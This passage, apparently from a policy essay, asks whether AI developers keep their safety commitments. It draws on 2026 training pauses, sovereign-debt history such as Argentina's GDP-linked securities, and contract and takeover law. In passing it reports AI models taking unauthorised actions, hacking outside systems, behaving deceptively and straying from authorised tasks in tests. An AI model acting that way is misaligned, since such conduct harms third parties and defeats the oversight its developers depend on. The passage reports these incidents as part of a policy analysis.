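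OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Sam Altman said that a new model would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases, so OpenAI gave up little immediate revenue. But it was under commercial pressure. Its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, on revenue of $6.7 billion, while Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion in revenue.

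刘 also reports that online commenters suspected laboratories could use safety pauses to explain away training runs that had gone badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders could not easily rule it out because they had no independent way to confirm the danger or the repairs.

### Stops that no published trigger clearly required

In 2026, developers also held back models and training when their published policies did not clearly require it. The table includes OpenAI's August pause for comparison.

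| Announced | What the company stopped | For how long | Reason it gave | Did a published trigger require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until it released a similar model with more safeguards | The model's hacking ability | Not clearly |
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Astra's possible "Critical" capability, and the Hugging Face incident | In part |
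| 1 September | Anthropic: some higher-risk training and cyber tests | Several weeks for the training | Unauthorised actions by its models | Not clearly |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It shelved the October release | Poor results in alignment tests | Not clearly |
| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment | Not clearly |

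Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with new safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A review by the research group Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. The restriction therefore had a plausible basis.

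In summer 2026, Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents it had disclosed in July. It also stopped training those models in higher-risk environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). When the company revealed this on 1 September, most of the reinforcement learning had already resumed. OpenAI had announced its own pause two weeks earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

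OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before the White House accord. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. But OpenAI's 2025 framework set no automatic requirements for deception, so outsiders could not have predicted from it that the company would hold back a deceptive model.

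News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed in November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the six weeks in Amodei's essay apply to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic moved the start from November to January. The model will presumably come out later as a result, which may be why some headlines mention a delayed release. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reports appears to be a separate measure, since Lotz also lists paused launches among Anthropic's voluntary steps.

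Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half its lead. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They may have thought the delay would cost little, or that a reputation for safety was worth more than six weeks.

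The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and is moving more than 100 others. This is probably a better sign of commitment than the delay, since those people would otherwise be building or running models.

### Judgement, policy or pressure

These stops could be read as evidence that discretion works. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example, because a company that stopped only when a listed threshold required it might have released the model. This supports Karnofsky's view that nobody can list in advance every situation in which a developer should stop.

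But a list of cases where companies stopped leaves out the times they used their discretion to carry on. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI later delayed a training run and shelved a model, so its judgement may have improved, or it may have needed an embarrassing incident first.

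Earlier safety policies may also have influenced what the companies did. In August, OpenAI explained its pause using its own framework, which had included the "Critical" level before Astra existed. Anthropic's six-week delay came less than three weeks after it declared that it had met its AI research threshold. Its policy did not require the delay, but the company's recommendations for models above that threshold include better protection of model weights.

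The summer pauses suggest that a written trigger was not essential. OpenAI had a published cyber threshold that Astra might have crossed. Anthropic also stopped part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, without declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Both companies had just learned that their models had broken into other people's systems, and those incidents alone might have been enough to make OpenAI pause.

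Public pressure is the hardest influence to separate because it was present nearly every time. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, Nolan reports. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

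Anthropic's summer pause fits less well with the idea that these decisions were mainly for show. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably have announced the pause when it began, rather than after most of the training had restarted. But the incidents had been public since July, so Anthropic had reason to expect questions about what it had done.

The policies probably mattered most by making companies look for danger. OpenAI could not have said that Astra might be "Critical" without testing for that level. Once a company has bad results on file, its staff can object to a release and journalists can later ask what managers knew. This benefit is smaller than automatically stopping a dangerous project, but it fits the events of 2026 better.

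Anthropic has now replaced part of its discretion with a rule. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Lotz describes the rule as experimental. Amodei has suggested a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, so Anthropic's own wait is at most about a quarter as long. The company will presumably decide which models advance the frontier. But the rule should apply regularly if Anthropic keeps making progress, which would provide more evidence of whether it keeps its promises than a threshold it crosses once.

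### A short record that companies wrote themselves

Too few promises have been triggered to establish how reliable developers are. Suppose we count ASL-3, OpenAI's two "High" classifications and its August pause as four promises kept out of four. If each case were independent, a developer that kept such promises only 47% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of keeping all four. The cases were not really independent, since three involved OpenAI.

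The companies also reported the crossings themselves. Suppose four more models had crossed a threshold, but their developers had missed this or kept quiet about it and added no safeguards. The public record would still show four out of four, although the true rate would be 50%. Immediate promises have a similar problem when they concern private matters such as security. This is one reason the Seoul deadline, which anyone could check, gives clearer evidence than the 2023 promise to protect model weights.

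Researchers also lack a comparison group. To measure the effect of a safety policy, they would need to compare developers that had one when their models became dangerous with similar developers that did not. Nearly all the leading developers adopted policies within about two years of each other, and the rest differ from them in size, country and business model.

Researchers might get a fairer comparison by looking at how long a single company took to respond to warnings in areas with a published threshold and in areas without one. They would need dated records of the warnings, including cases where the company decided to continue, and developers do not routinely publish these.

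## Reputation and contingent repayment in sovereign debt

Governments have a much longer record than AI developers of making promises that nobody can easily enforce. If a company fails to repay a loan, a court can sell its factories to pay its lenders. Lenders can rarely seize the assets of a country that defaults. *The Pure Theory of Country Risk* (Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz, 1986) points out that a country's wealth is therefore a poor guide to how much they can safely lend it. Investors still lend governments enormous sums, and governments usually repay.

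*A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* considers three reasons a country might repay its lenders: they hold collateral, it wants to protect its reputation, or they could disrupt its trade and payments. Most developing countries hold few assets abroad compared with what they owe, which leaves reputation and sanctions as the main explanations.

### Why a country might repay

*Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) and a companion article gave the standard account of reputation in sovereign debt. A country's income rises and falls, so it borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. If it defaults, nobody lends to it again. In each good year, the government compares the money it would save by defaulting with the value of being able to borrow in future bad years. Lenders make the same comparison and refuse to lend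 more than the country would choose to repay.

Suppose a country's income alternates between 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones. It borrows 20 in each bad year at 5% interest and repays 21 in the next good year, so it spends 100 in bad years and 99 in good ones. If it defaults in a good year, it can spend all 120 that year, but from then on its spending swings between 80 and 120.

Economists often measure welfare by the logarithm of spending, so that an extra dollar is worth more in a lean year. Let β be the weight the government gives to next year compared with this year. It repays if

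ln 99 + β ln 100 ≥ ln 120 + β ln 80

This holds if β is at least 0.86. A more impatient government would default. When β is 0.9, the country would repay a loan of 24 but not one of 25, so lenders will lend no more than about 24. This is the earlier condition for keeping a promise without a court, where the promisor could lose access to credit.

### Why the threat might be empty

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, found a serious problem with this account. A country that can't borrow may still be able to save. Suppose the country in the example refuses to repay its 21. It puts 20 in a foreign bank at 5% interest and spends the remaining 1. In the next bad year it withdraws 21, and in the next good year it deposits 20 again.

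| What the country does | Spending in a good year | Spending in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps borrowing and repaying | 99 | 100 |
| Defaults and cannot save | 120 | 80 |
| Defaults and saves | 100 | 101 |

The country that defaults and saves can spend 1 more every year, forever. It no longer needs the lenders, so their threat to cut it off does not deter it from defaulting.

Real incomes don't alternate so neatly, so the general argument uses insurance as well as savings:

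1. The country waits until the value of its debt reaches its highest point.
2. It stops paying its lenders and gives the money to a foreign insurer. In return, the insurer promises to pay out whenever the old lenders would have lent.
3. Because the debt was at its peak, the money it no longer owes covers this insurance and leaves something over.
4. Lenders foresee this and refuse to let the debt get that high. Some lower level then becomes the peak, and the same reasoning applies again, until nobody lends anything.

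Bulow and Rogoff concluded that, under fairly general conditions, lending to small countries has to rest on direct sanctions. Their argument assumes that someone will accept a defaulter's money and reliably return it. If the old creditors could seize the deposit, or if insurers refused to deal with defaulters, the threat of losing access to future loans would again deter default.

Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, give another reason reputation can lead a country to repay. They agree that a country able to save may default if it risks only its access to loans, but a country also depends on trust in many other relationships. In the example, defaulting gains the country 1 a year. If the default also drove away trade and investment worth 2 a year, the country would repay. Trading partners and investors would leave only if they took the default as a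 sign of how the government would treat them.

### How long lenders remember

For decades the evidence seemed to favour the sceptics. Most studies found that defaulting countries did not pay much more to borrow afterwards, and that many could borrow again within about two years. But these studies usually treated every default alike, whether creditors lost a little or nearly everything.

Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, measured creditors' losses in 180 debt restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. They compared the present value of the new debt creditors received with that of the old debt they gave up. The average loss, or haircut, was 37%, and half the cases fell between 23% and 53%.

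When creditors' losses in a restructuring (the "haircut") were 22 percentage points larger, the country's borrowing costs were about 1.5 percentage points higher in the first year afterward and still 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth. The country was also about half as likely to return to international capital markets in any given year.

These penalties are substantial but may not deter a default. Suppose a country that owes $50 billion saves $11 billion by imposing an extra loss of 22 percentage points on its creditors. If it then borrows $10 billion, the higher interest rate costs it $150 million in the first year and $70 million in the fifth. Losing access to credit altogether could cost far more, but only if the country needs to borrow.

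The study also can't fully separate punishment by lenders from their ordinary caution. Countries in the deepest trouble tend to impose the largest losses, and lenders would charge them more anyway. Cruces and Trebesch control for fixed differences between countries, but a country's prospects can also worsen over time. Governments also have other reasons to repay, since a default can badly damage domestic banks that hold their bonds.

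### Argentina's promise to pay if it grew

Some governments have promised payments that depend on how well their economies do, which makes the promises much more like a developer's conditional commitments. Argentina defaulted on more than $80 billion of debt in 2001, and its 2005 restructuring cost creditors about 75% of what they were owed.

Argentine officials expected long-run growth of about 3% a year, while some creditors thought 4.5% or 5% was possible. Argentina addressed this disagreement by giving creditors extra securities that would pay out if growth beat the official forecast, according to the High Court judgment in a later dispute, *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (Picken, 2023).

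The securities run until 2035. Popplewell (2024), in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, the Court of Appeal judgment, sets out three conditions for a payment:

- Argentina's gross domestic product (GDP), adjusted for inflation, had to be above the figure for that year in an agreed table.
- GDP also had to grow faster that year than the figures in the table, which rise by 3% a year from 2015.
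- Total payments could not exceed 48% of a security's face amount.

If a year met these conditions, the holders shared 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeded the level in the table. Early drafts had no growth condition, but officials added one so that Argentina would not have to pay after a year of weak growth.

The promise worked for several years. Argentina paid about $10 billion in total, and both sides agreed that it owed nothing for 2009 and 2012, when growth was slow.

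### The change of base year

To adjust GDP for inflation, statisticians value each year's output at the prices of a chosen base year. Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, which operates under the economy ministry, used 1993 until March 2014, when it published its first figures based on 2004. INDEC had good reasons to change. International guidance recommends a new base year every five to ten years, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was concerned that the old method overstated Argentina's GDP.

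The new method also changed the growth rates, sometimes greatly. Growth in 2008 was 6.76% under the old method but would have been 3.10% under the new one. For 2013 the new figure was 2.93%, below the 3.22% that Argentina calculated the securities required, and in December 2014 it announced that it would not pay. Had growth been 0.29 percentage points higher, it would have owed about €1.3 billion on the securities issued in euros alone.

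The contract had anticipated a change of base year, and the dispute was about how to adjust the table. Let B be the table's figure for a year, O that year's actual GDP in 1993 prices, and N the same year's GDP in the new prices. The contract replaces B with B × N/O. The first condition then becomes

N > B × N/O

which simplifies to O > B. The new figure cancels out, leaving the old one to decide. The same thing happens with the growth condition if the adjustment is made every year, as the investors argued. Argentina argued for a single adjustment, based on 2012, which would keep the table's original growth rates and compare them with growth under the new method.

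Guillermo Nielsen, who led Argentina's 2005 restructuring, publicly sided with the investors' reading in 2014. He put the adjusted growth requirement at about 1.38%. Together with the other two percentages, that figure implies growth of roughly 4.8% under the old method, well above the 3.22% in the table.

### One promise in two countries' courts

Picken ruled for the investors in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2024. Popplewell accepted that Argentina's version was sensible and in some ways preferable, since it avoided using 1993 methods to measure a modern economy until 2034. But the contract's wording, which skilled lawyers on both sides had examined, clearly required the investors' version.

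INDEC had stopped publishing GDP in 1993 prices, so the official figure the contract required did not exist. The English courts found that Argentina had an unwritten duty to publish whatever data the securities required. In New York, the investors lost at first. A 2020 ruling, described in a 2021 opinion by Judge Loretta Preska, held that the contract did not allow holders to substitute another calculation for the official one.

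The investors changed their claim, but it later failed for a different reason. A clause in the contract stopped individual holders from suing until they had met several conditions, including a written request to the trustee from at least 25% of holders, according to Hedgeweek's *Argentina secures dismissal of hedge fund bond suits*. The clause made an exception for suits over principal or interest, but the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held in *Argentine GDP-Linked Securities Litigation* (2025) that a payment that depends on economic growth is neither. The court did not decide whether Argentina owed the money.

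The English and American courts therefore did not disagree about what happened in 2013. The American investors lost because they had not followed the procedure for suing. Because the promise was conditional, they also could not use the exception that protects ordinary lenders.

Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Fails to Stop Suit Over GDP-Linked Securities Payments* (2025) reports that the trustee, Bank of New York Mellon, can still pursue part of a separate case over later years, in which the plaintiffs alleged that Argentina had failed to pay at least $5 billion. The judge dismissed the claims for 2014 to 2016 as too late, according to *S&C Obtains Dismissal of Claims for Argentina in Litigation Over GDP-Linked Securities* (2025), from Argentina's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell.

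Winning in London has not brought the investors most of their money either. BNN Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024) reports that the UK Supreme Court refused to hear Argentina's appeal in October 2024, which left the country 45 days to pay. The investors claimed the $337 million that Argentina had put up as security for permission to appeal, according to Buenos Aires Herald's *GDP coupon case* (2024). El Cronista later reported that the IMF counted €1.53 billion as owed under the judgment and that the investors had received no payment proposal. In July 2026, an analyst quoted in Noticias y Protagonistas' *Sebastián Maril* (2026) still described the judgment as a debt Argentina had to find the money to pay.

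### When the promisor measures its own trigger

The investors also accused Argentina of producing its 2013 figures in bad faith. Picken did not need to decide this, and in the case about later years, Preska dismissed a bad-faith claim by the trustee. But a promisor can get out of a promise of this kind without falsifying anything.

INDEC had already published figures for three quarters of 2013 in 1993 prices and had the data for the fourth. Popplewell notes that Argentina would have owed the payment if INDEC had finished the year in those prices and switched in 2014. English law forbids a party to make such a choice arbitrarily or for an improper purpose, but it does not stop a government from choosing whichever of two reasonable dates costs it less.

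A developer that rewords its capability thresholds has similar freedom. The Argentine contract suggests three protections. One is to keep publishing results under the old definition after adopting a new one, so that outsiders can see whether the change removed a duty. Another is to say who will calculate a figure if the developer stops publishing it. The third is to name someone who can sue without first organising a quarter of the beneficiaries.

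The old measure becomes less useful the longer it is kept. Argentina's 1993 method was already twenty years out of date when INDEC replaced it, and tests of AI models become useless much faster. A developer might therefore publish both measures for a year or two and let an outside evaluator decide when the old one is no longer useful.

Ukraine's GDP warrants had a different weakness, which was the trigger itself. Ukraine issued them when it restructured its debt in 2015, and they paid if growth exceeded 3% and the economy was above a minimum size in dollars. The economy shrank by nearly 30% in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and grew by more than 5% in 2023. This rebound triggered a payment, although the economy was still about a quarter smaller than before the invasion. Argentina's first condition would probably have prevented such a payment, because it required GDP to reach a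 scheduled level that rose over time.

Ukraine withheld the payment in 2025, and that December the holders agreed to exchange their warrants for ordinary bonds. The trigger had worked badly, but Ukraine could not rewrite it on its own and had to offer the holders something they preferred to the warrants.

### What lenders added to reputation

Lenders have relied on more than a borrower's reputation. They often insist on a foreign governing law, such as that of England or New York, because a government can change its own laws. They have sometimes obtained collateral as well, which backed some of the payments on the Brady bonds that many countries issued around 1990. Argentina's deposit in London served a similar purpose, and it was much easier to collect than the rest of the judgment.

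Other clauses deal with disagreements among lenders. A collective action clause lets a large majority accept new terms on behalf of everyone. If the required majority is 75% and holders of 80% of a bond accept a loss, the other 20% must accept it too. The clause makes a promise easier to change, but only with the consent of most of the people it was made to.

Argentina's older bonds had no such clause, so some creditors refused the 2005 and 2010 exchanges and sued for full payment. Argentina had promised in these bonds that its payment obligations would "rank at least equally" with its other foreign debt, as quoted in National Law Review. In *NML Capital v. Argentina*, the creditors used this promise to get around the difficulty of seizing a country's assets.

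In February 2012 a New York judge barred Argentina from paying the holders of its new bonds unless it also made a proportionate payment to the holdout creditors who had sued (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2016). If Argentina paid the new bondholders in full, it had to pay those creditors in full too. The appeal court upheld the order in *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (Parker, 2013). Argentina wanted to keep paying its new bonds, and the money passed through banks that had to obey American courts. It defaulted on those bonds in 2014 instead of complying, but a new government settled with the main group of holdouts in 2016.

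The remedy has limits. In *Bison Bee LLC v. Republic of Argentina*, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit repeated that a country does not necessarily break this promise when it pays one creditor and not another. The remedy was also slow. Diamante (2026), in *Tras 25 años, la Argentina cerró el último capítulo del default*, reports that Argentina settled the last lawsuits from the 2001 default only in June 2026, when it agreed to pay $171 million to two funds that accepted 30–35% less than the courts had awarded them.

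### Who would play the lender's part

AI developers also repeatedly need support from people who can refuse it. OpenAI's operating losses were running at about $49 billion a year in mid-2026, and it needs investors to cover them. In this respect it resembles the borrower in Eaton and Gersovitz's model, and its investors could punish it severely by refusing further funding.

Investors have much less reason to punish a broken promise than a lender has. A default costs the lender money, whereas investors may profit when a developer drops a promise to the public. OpenAI's investors gained directly when it removed the caps on their returns. The company's valuation has more than doubled since then, despite earlier reports that it had neglected its compute pledge. Investors do not seem to punish caution either, at least when it costs little, since Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a six-week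 training delay. Many other things affect these prices, but there is no sign in them that investors punish broken safety promises.

Customers have not visibly punished developers for dropping commitments either. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and by August it reported higher revenue than OpenAI. It might have sold more if it had kept the promise, but any penalty was too small to stop its growth.

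Staff have the strongest record of reacting. When Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, Leike complained publicly. The company lost two prominent researchers, but also two people who might have objected to its next decision. Staff can do much more when they act together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. But they used this power against the directors of a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity, and many of the employees owned a stake in the company's profits.

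Bulow and Rogoff's objection also applies to developers. Suppose a developer needs $20 billion a year from investors, and a promise requires it to hold back a model that would earn $40 billion. If it releases the model anyway, it can do without investors for two years. The objection may be stronger for developers than for countries, because a country that defaults has to save the money it kept, while a developer that breaks its promise may gain a new source of income that makes investors' refusal to fund it harmless.

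Kehoe and Cole's answer might help here, because a developer also makes promises about privacy, reliability and price, and a business customer might wonder whether a company that drops its safety commitments will keep those promises. But partners can often distinguish between different kinds of promises. For years, Argentina paid the creditors who had accepted its exchange offers while refusing to pay those who had not. A developer could likewise keep every promise to its paying customers while breaking the ones it made to the public.

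### No sum due and no second chance

Cruces and Trebesch found a clear penalty partly because they could measure how much each creditor group had lost. A safety promise has no equivalent figure. If one developer finishes a test three days late and another releases a model without the security it promised, each counts as one breach in a simple tally. An outside body could record which safeguard was missing, for how long and on which models. That record would help customers and officials react in proportion to the breach, though it would not give them a single number.

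A creditor that loses 37% of its money can refuse to make the next loan, but withdrawing trust from an AI developer after its model causes a catastrophe would come too late to protect anyone. People would have to judge the developer earlier, by whether it keeps smaller promises that come due regularly. Even a record of kept promises is imperfect evidence that the developer will keep a later one, since Argentina had paid about $10 billion on its GDP-linked securities before it refused the payment for 2013.

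Courts can reach most of a developer's offices, bank accounts and data centres, so a creditor with a valid judgment would find it much easier to collect than Argentina's investors have. In this respect developers are better placed than governments to make believable promises, but only when a promise gives someone a legal claim.

The equal-treatment order in the NML case suggests what that claim might contain. A developer could sign a contract with an independent trustee, promising not to pay dividends, buy back shares or launch new models while a required safeguard was overdue. The trustee would only have to show that the safeguard was late and ask a court to block the dividend, buyback or launch, without putting a price on the danger to the public. Cloud companies that sell the developer's models could join the contract and agree to stop new launches, much as the banks had to stop Argentina's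 payments.

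## Enforcing company pledges in court

A trustee could take a developer to court only over a legally binding promise, and most public statements by companies are not binding. In the United States and England, a promise generally becomes enforceable when its terms are definite enough for a judge to apply and the person who received it gave something in return, known as *consideration*. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without consideration, under a rule called *promissory estoppel*, because someone reasonably relied on the promise and would otherwise suffer unfairly. Whoever sues also needs standing, which is the legal right to bring the claim.

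The consideration for a pledge can be tiny. Bridge, in *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, notes that in the US a $1 payment to an AI developer could support its promise to share a windfall. Scots law requires no consideration at all. English law requires it for ordinary contracts, and people can use their reliance on a promise as a defence but can't sue on that reliance alone.

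### Charitable pledges

Donors usually get nothing back for their gifts, so pledges to charity have long tested these rules. In June 1921 Mary Yates Johnston signed a pledge to pay Allegheny College in Pennsylvania $5,000 thirty days after her death. The money would go into a fund, named after her, to educate students preparing for the ministry. She paid $1,000 early, in December 1923, and the college set it aside for a scholarship. Seven months later she withdrew her promise. After she died, the college sued her executor for the rest.

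In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown*, Cardozo (1927) ruled for the college, and four of the other six judges agreed. He reasoned that by accepting the $1,000, the college had taken on a duty to publicise the fund under Johnston's name, and that this duty counted as consideration (something given in return), however little it was worth. He added that New York courts already accepted reliance in place of consideration for charitable pledges, though he did not need that rule here. Judge Kellogg dissented because he thought Johnston had offered a gift, and he saw no reason to "strain ourselves to make it, not a gift, but a trade".

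Iowa's Supreme Court went further in *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Co.* (1974). A telephone company had written to a college promising $15,000 over three years, and the college later failed. The court enforced the promise without requiring proof that anyone had relied on it. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, included the same rule in its 1981 restatement of contract law.

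Other states are stricter. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), a dying man had promised a synagogue $25,000 in front of witnesses but put nothing in writing. The synagogue planned to use the money to turn a storage room into a library. The highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce the promise because the synagogue had given nothing in return and had only put the sum in its budget.

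A charity's chance of collecting an unpaid pledge depends on the state. It is best when the donor promised a specific sum in writing and the charity has begun to act on the promise. A charity that wins in court normally gets the unpaid balance.

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity but have left open who will receive it. Even under Iowa's generous rule, a charity would have to show that a founder had promised the money to it. A founder who signed over a stated number of shares to a named charity, payable on a stated date, would be in much the same position as Johnston.

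### Promises made during takeovers

In September 2009 the American food company Kraft was trying to buy Cadbury, the British chocolate maker. Cadbury planned to close its Somerdale factory near Bristol and move production to Poland, but Kraft said it believed it could keep the factory open. Kraft won control of Cadbury in February 2010 and announced a week later that Somerdale would close, with the loss of about 400 jobs.

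The Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, publicly censured Kraft that May. It accepted that Kraft had been sincere, but found that Kraft had no reasonable basis for its belief because it did not know how far Cadbury's move had progressed. The censure embarrassed Kraft but did not lead it to reopen the factory.

The next big test was Pfizer's failed bid for the drug company AstraZeneca in 2014. Pfizer offered five-year commitments on British research, but reserved the right to adjust them if circumstances changed significantly. In January 2015 the Panel introduced rules that make bidders choose between two kinds of statement. A bidder can state its intentions, honestly and on reasonable grounds, or give a *post-offer undertaking*, which binds it for a stated period.

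An undertaking must be precise enough for an outsider to assess objectively, and cannot depend on the bidder's own judgement. The bidder must also state in advance any circumstances that would excuse it from complying. The Panel can demand progress reports, require an independent supervisor, and ask a court to order compliance.

The Japanese investment company SoftBank gave undertakings of this kind when it bought the British chip designer ARM for about £24 billion in 2016. It promised to keep ARM's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British workforce within five years. Anyone with the staff numbers could tell whether SoftBank had kept the workforce promise, whereas Kraft's critics had to argue about what the company had reasonably believed. The undertakings expired in September 2021. Six months later ARM announced that it would cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide, with many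 of the losses in Britain.

The British rules would suit AI developers quite well because they let a company speak freely about its hopes while making clear which statements bind it. Anthropic's policy separates the safeguards it plans from those it recommends to the industry, but no outside body can enforce either list.

### Promises to one party that benefit another

Sometimes people can enforce a promise that a company made to somebody else. Motorola owned patents that any company needed to make products using common Wi-Fi and video standards. It had promised the organisations that set those standards that it would license the patents to everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In October 2010 it made Microsoft two offers, one for the Wi-Fi patents and one for the video patents. Each asked for 2.25% of the price of every product, or $4.50 on a $200 Xbox.

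Microsoft had not negotiated Motorola's promises, but the court let it sue for breach of contract as a *third-party beneficiary*, someone the parties to a contract intended to benefit. In 2013 the judge set the royalties for each Xbox at about 3.5 cents for the Wi-Fi patents and half a cent for the video patents. A jury then awarded Microsoft $14.5 million for Motorola's breach, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2015.

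The judge was able to put a figure on the vague word "reasonable" partly because he could compare what other companies paid for similar patents. Courts have no such prices to help them decide what level of catastrophic risk is "reasonable."

The public has a much weaker claim than Microsoft had. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), several companies took federal money and in return promised to train and employ hundreds of jobless people in East Los Angeles. Residents sued when the jobs did not appear. California's Supreme Court ruled that they could not enforce the contracts, because the government had been buying a public benefit and had not meant to give each resident a right to sue. The contracts already required the companies to refund money to the government if they failed to perform.

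An AI developer's promise to the White House would probably meet the same objection, even if it were a contract. A promise to a standards body might hold up better in court if it named who could enforce it. Business customers and rival developers would be the most plausible claimants, since they have lawyers and something to gain, though antitrust law limits what rivals can agree to.

### Misleading customers and investors

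A company can also face legal action over a promise that is not a contract. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It must show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices, but it does not have to prove consideration or that any particular person relied on the statement.

In one Federal Trade Commission case, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had told users that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept the photos indefinitely. It also used some customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts and the facial recognition models it had built with photos from the app. The company paid no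 fine, but it lost much of what it had gained from the photos when it had to delete the models.

The settlement is encouraging for enforcing AI companies' promises because its remedy applied to the models themselves. But the FTC would have to show that a developer's policy mattered to customers. Ever's users had a direct interest in their own photos, whereas a chatbot subscriber may not consider the developer's policy on biological weapons when choosing a product. A developer is also harder to accuse of deception if it openly replaces its policy before acting contrary to the old one. Customers can't bring these claims under the federal law, so they depend on the FTC's priorities.

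Investors can sue over false statements, but courts expect those statements to be more definite than a declaration of values. Hewlett-Packard strengthened its code of conduct after a spying scandal in 2006, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly endorsed it. Hurd resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the code, partly by submitting inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued the company. In 2017 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected the claim. It ruled that the code expressed aspirations, which nobody could prove false, and that Hewlett-Packard had not promised that every executive would follow it.

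Under this ruling, an AI company that says it "takes safety seriously" is fairly well protected from investor lawsuits, but investors could sue if it falsely says that an outside evaluator tested a model before release, because that is a statement of fact. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public, it also faces a stricter rule for its prospectus, under which investors don't have to prove that it meant to mislead them. But investors can recover only what they lost on their shares, so they have nothing to claim if a developer breaks a safety promise and its profits rise.

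### Policies that a company can rewrite

Some employees took their jobs because of a company's safety policy, which might make them better placed to enforce it, but they would have to deal with *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, which California's Supreme Court decided in 2000. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell promised to find its managers other management jobs if it eliminated theirs. It said it would keep this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In 1991 it announced that it would end the policy the following April, and some managers who later lost their jobs sued.

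The company won even though it did not show that the stated condition had occurred. The court held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits employees have already earned. Three of the seven judges dissented.

Anthropic's 2023 policy gave the company more freedom than Pacific Bell's did, because it expressly allowed amendments. The engineer in the earlier example, who gave up about $240,000 in pay because of the pause commitment, would have a difficult case. Under the older rule that Cardozo described, giving up another opportunity is not consideration unless the company sought it in exchange for the promise. The engineer could argue reliance instead, but a judge would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on a document that Anthropic could change. If the engineer won, the court would probably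 award some of the lost pay but would be very unlikely to order a pause in training.

The engineer would have a better claim if Anthropic had broken the rule while it was still in force, or had put the promise in the employment contract. Employees could also use *Asmus* to argue that Anthropic gave too little notice, since Pacific Bell announced its change several months ahead, while Anthropic's version 3.0 took effect the day it was announced.

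### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the fullest test so far of whether a court will hold an AI developer to its founding promises. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and be open source. He argued that this created a *charitable trust*, which requires whoever holds the money to use it for a stated public purpose.

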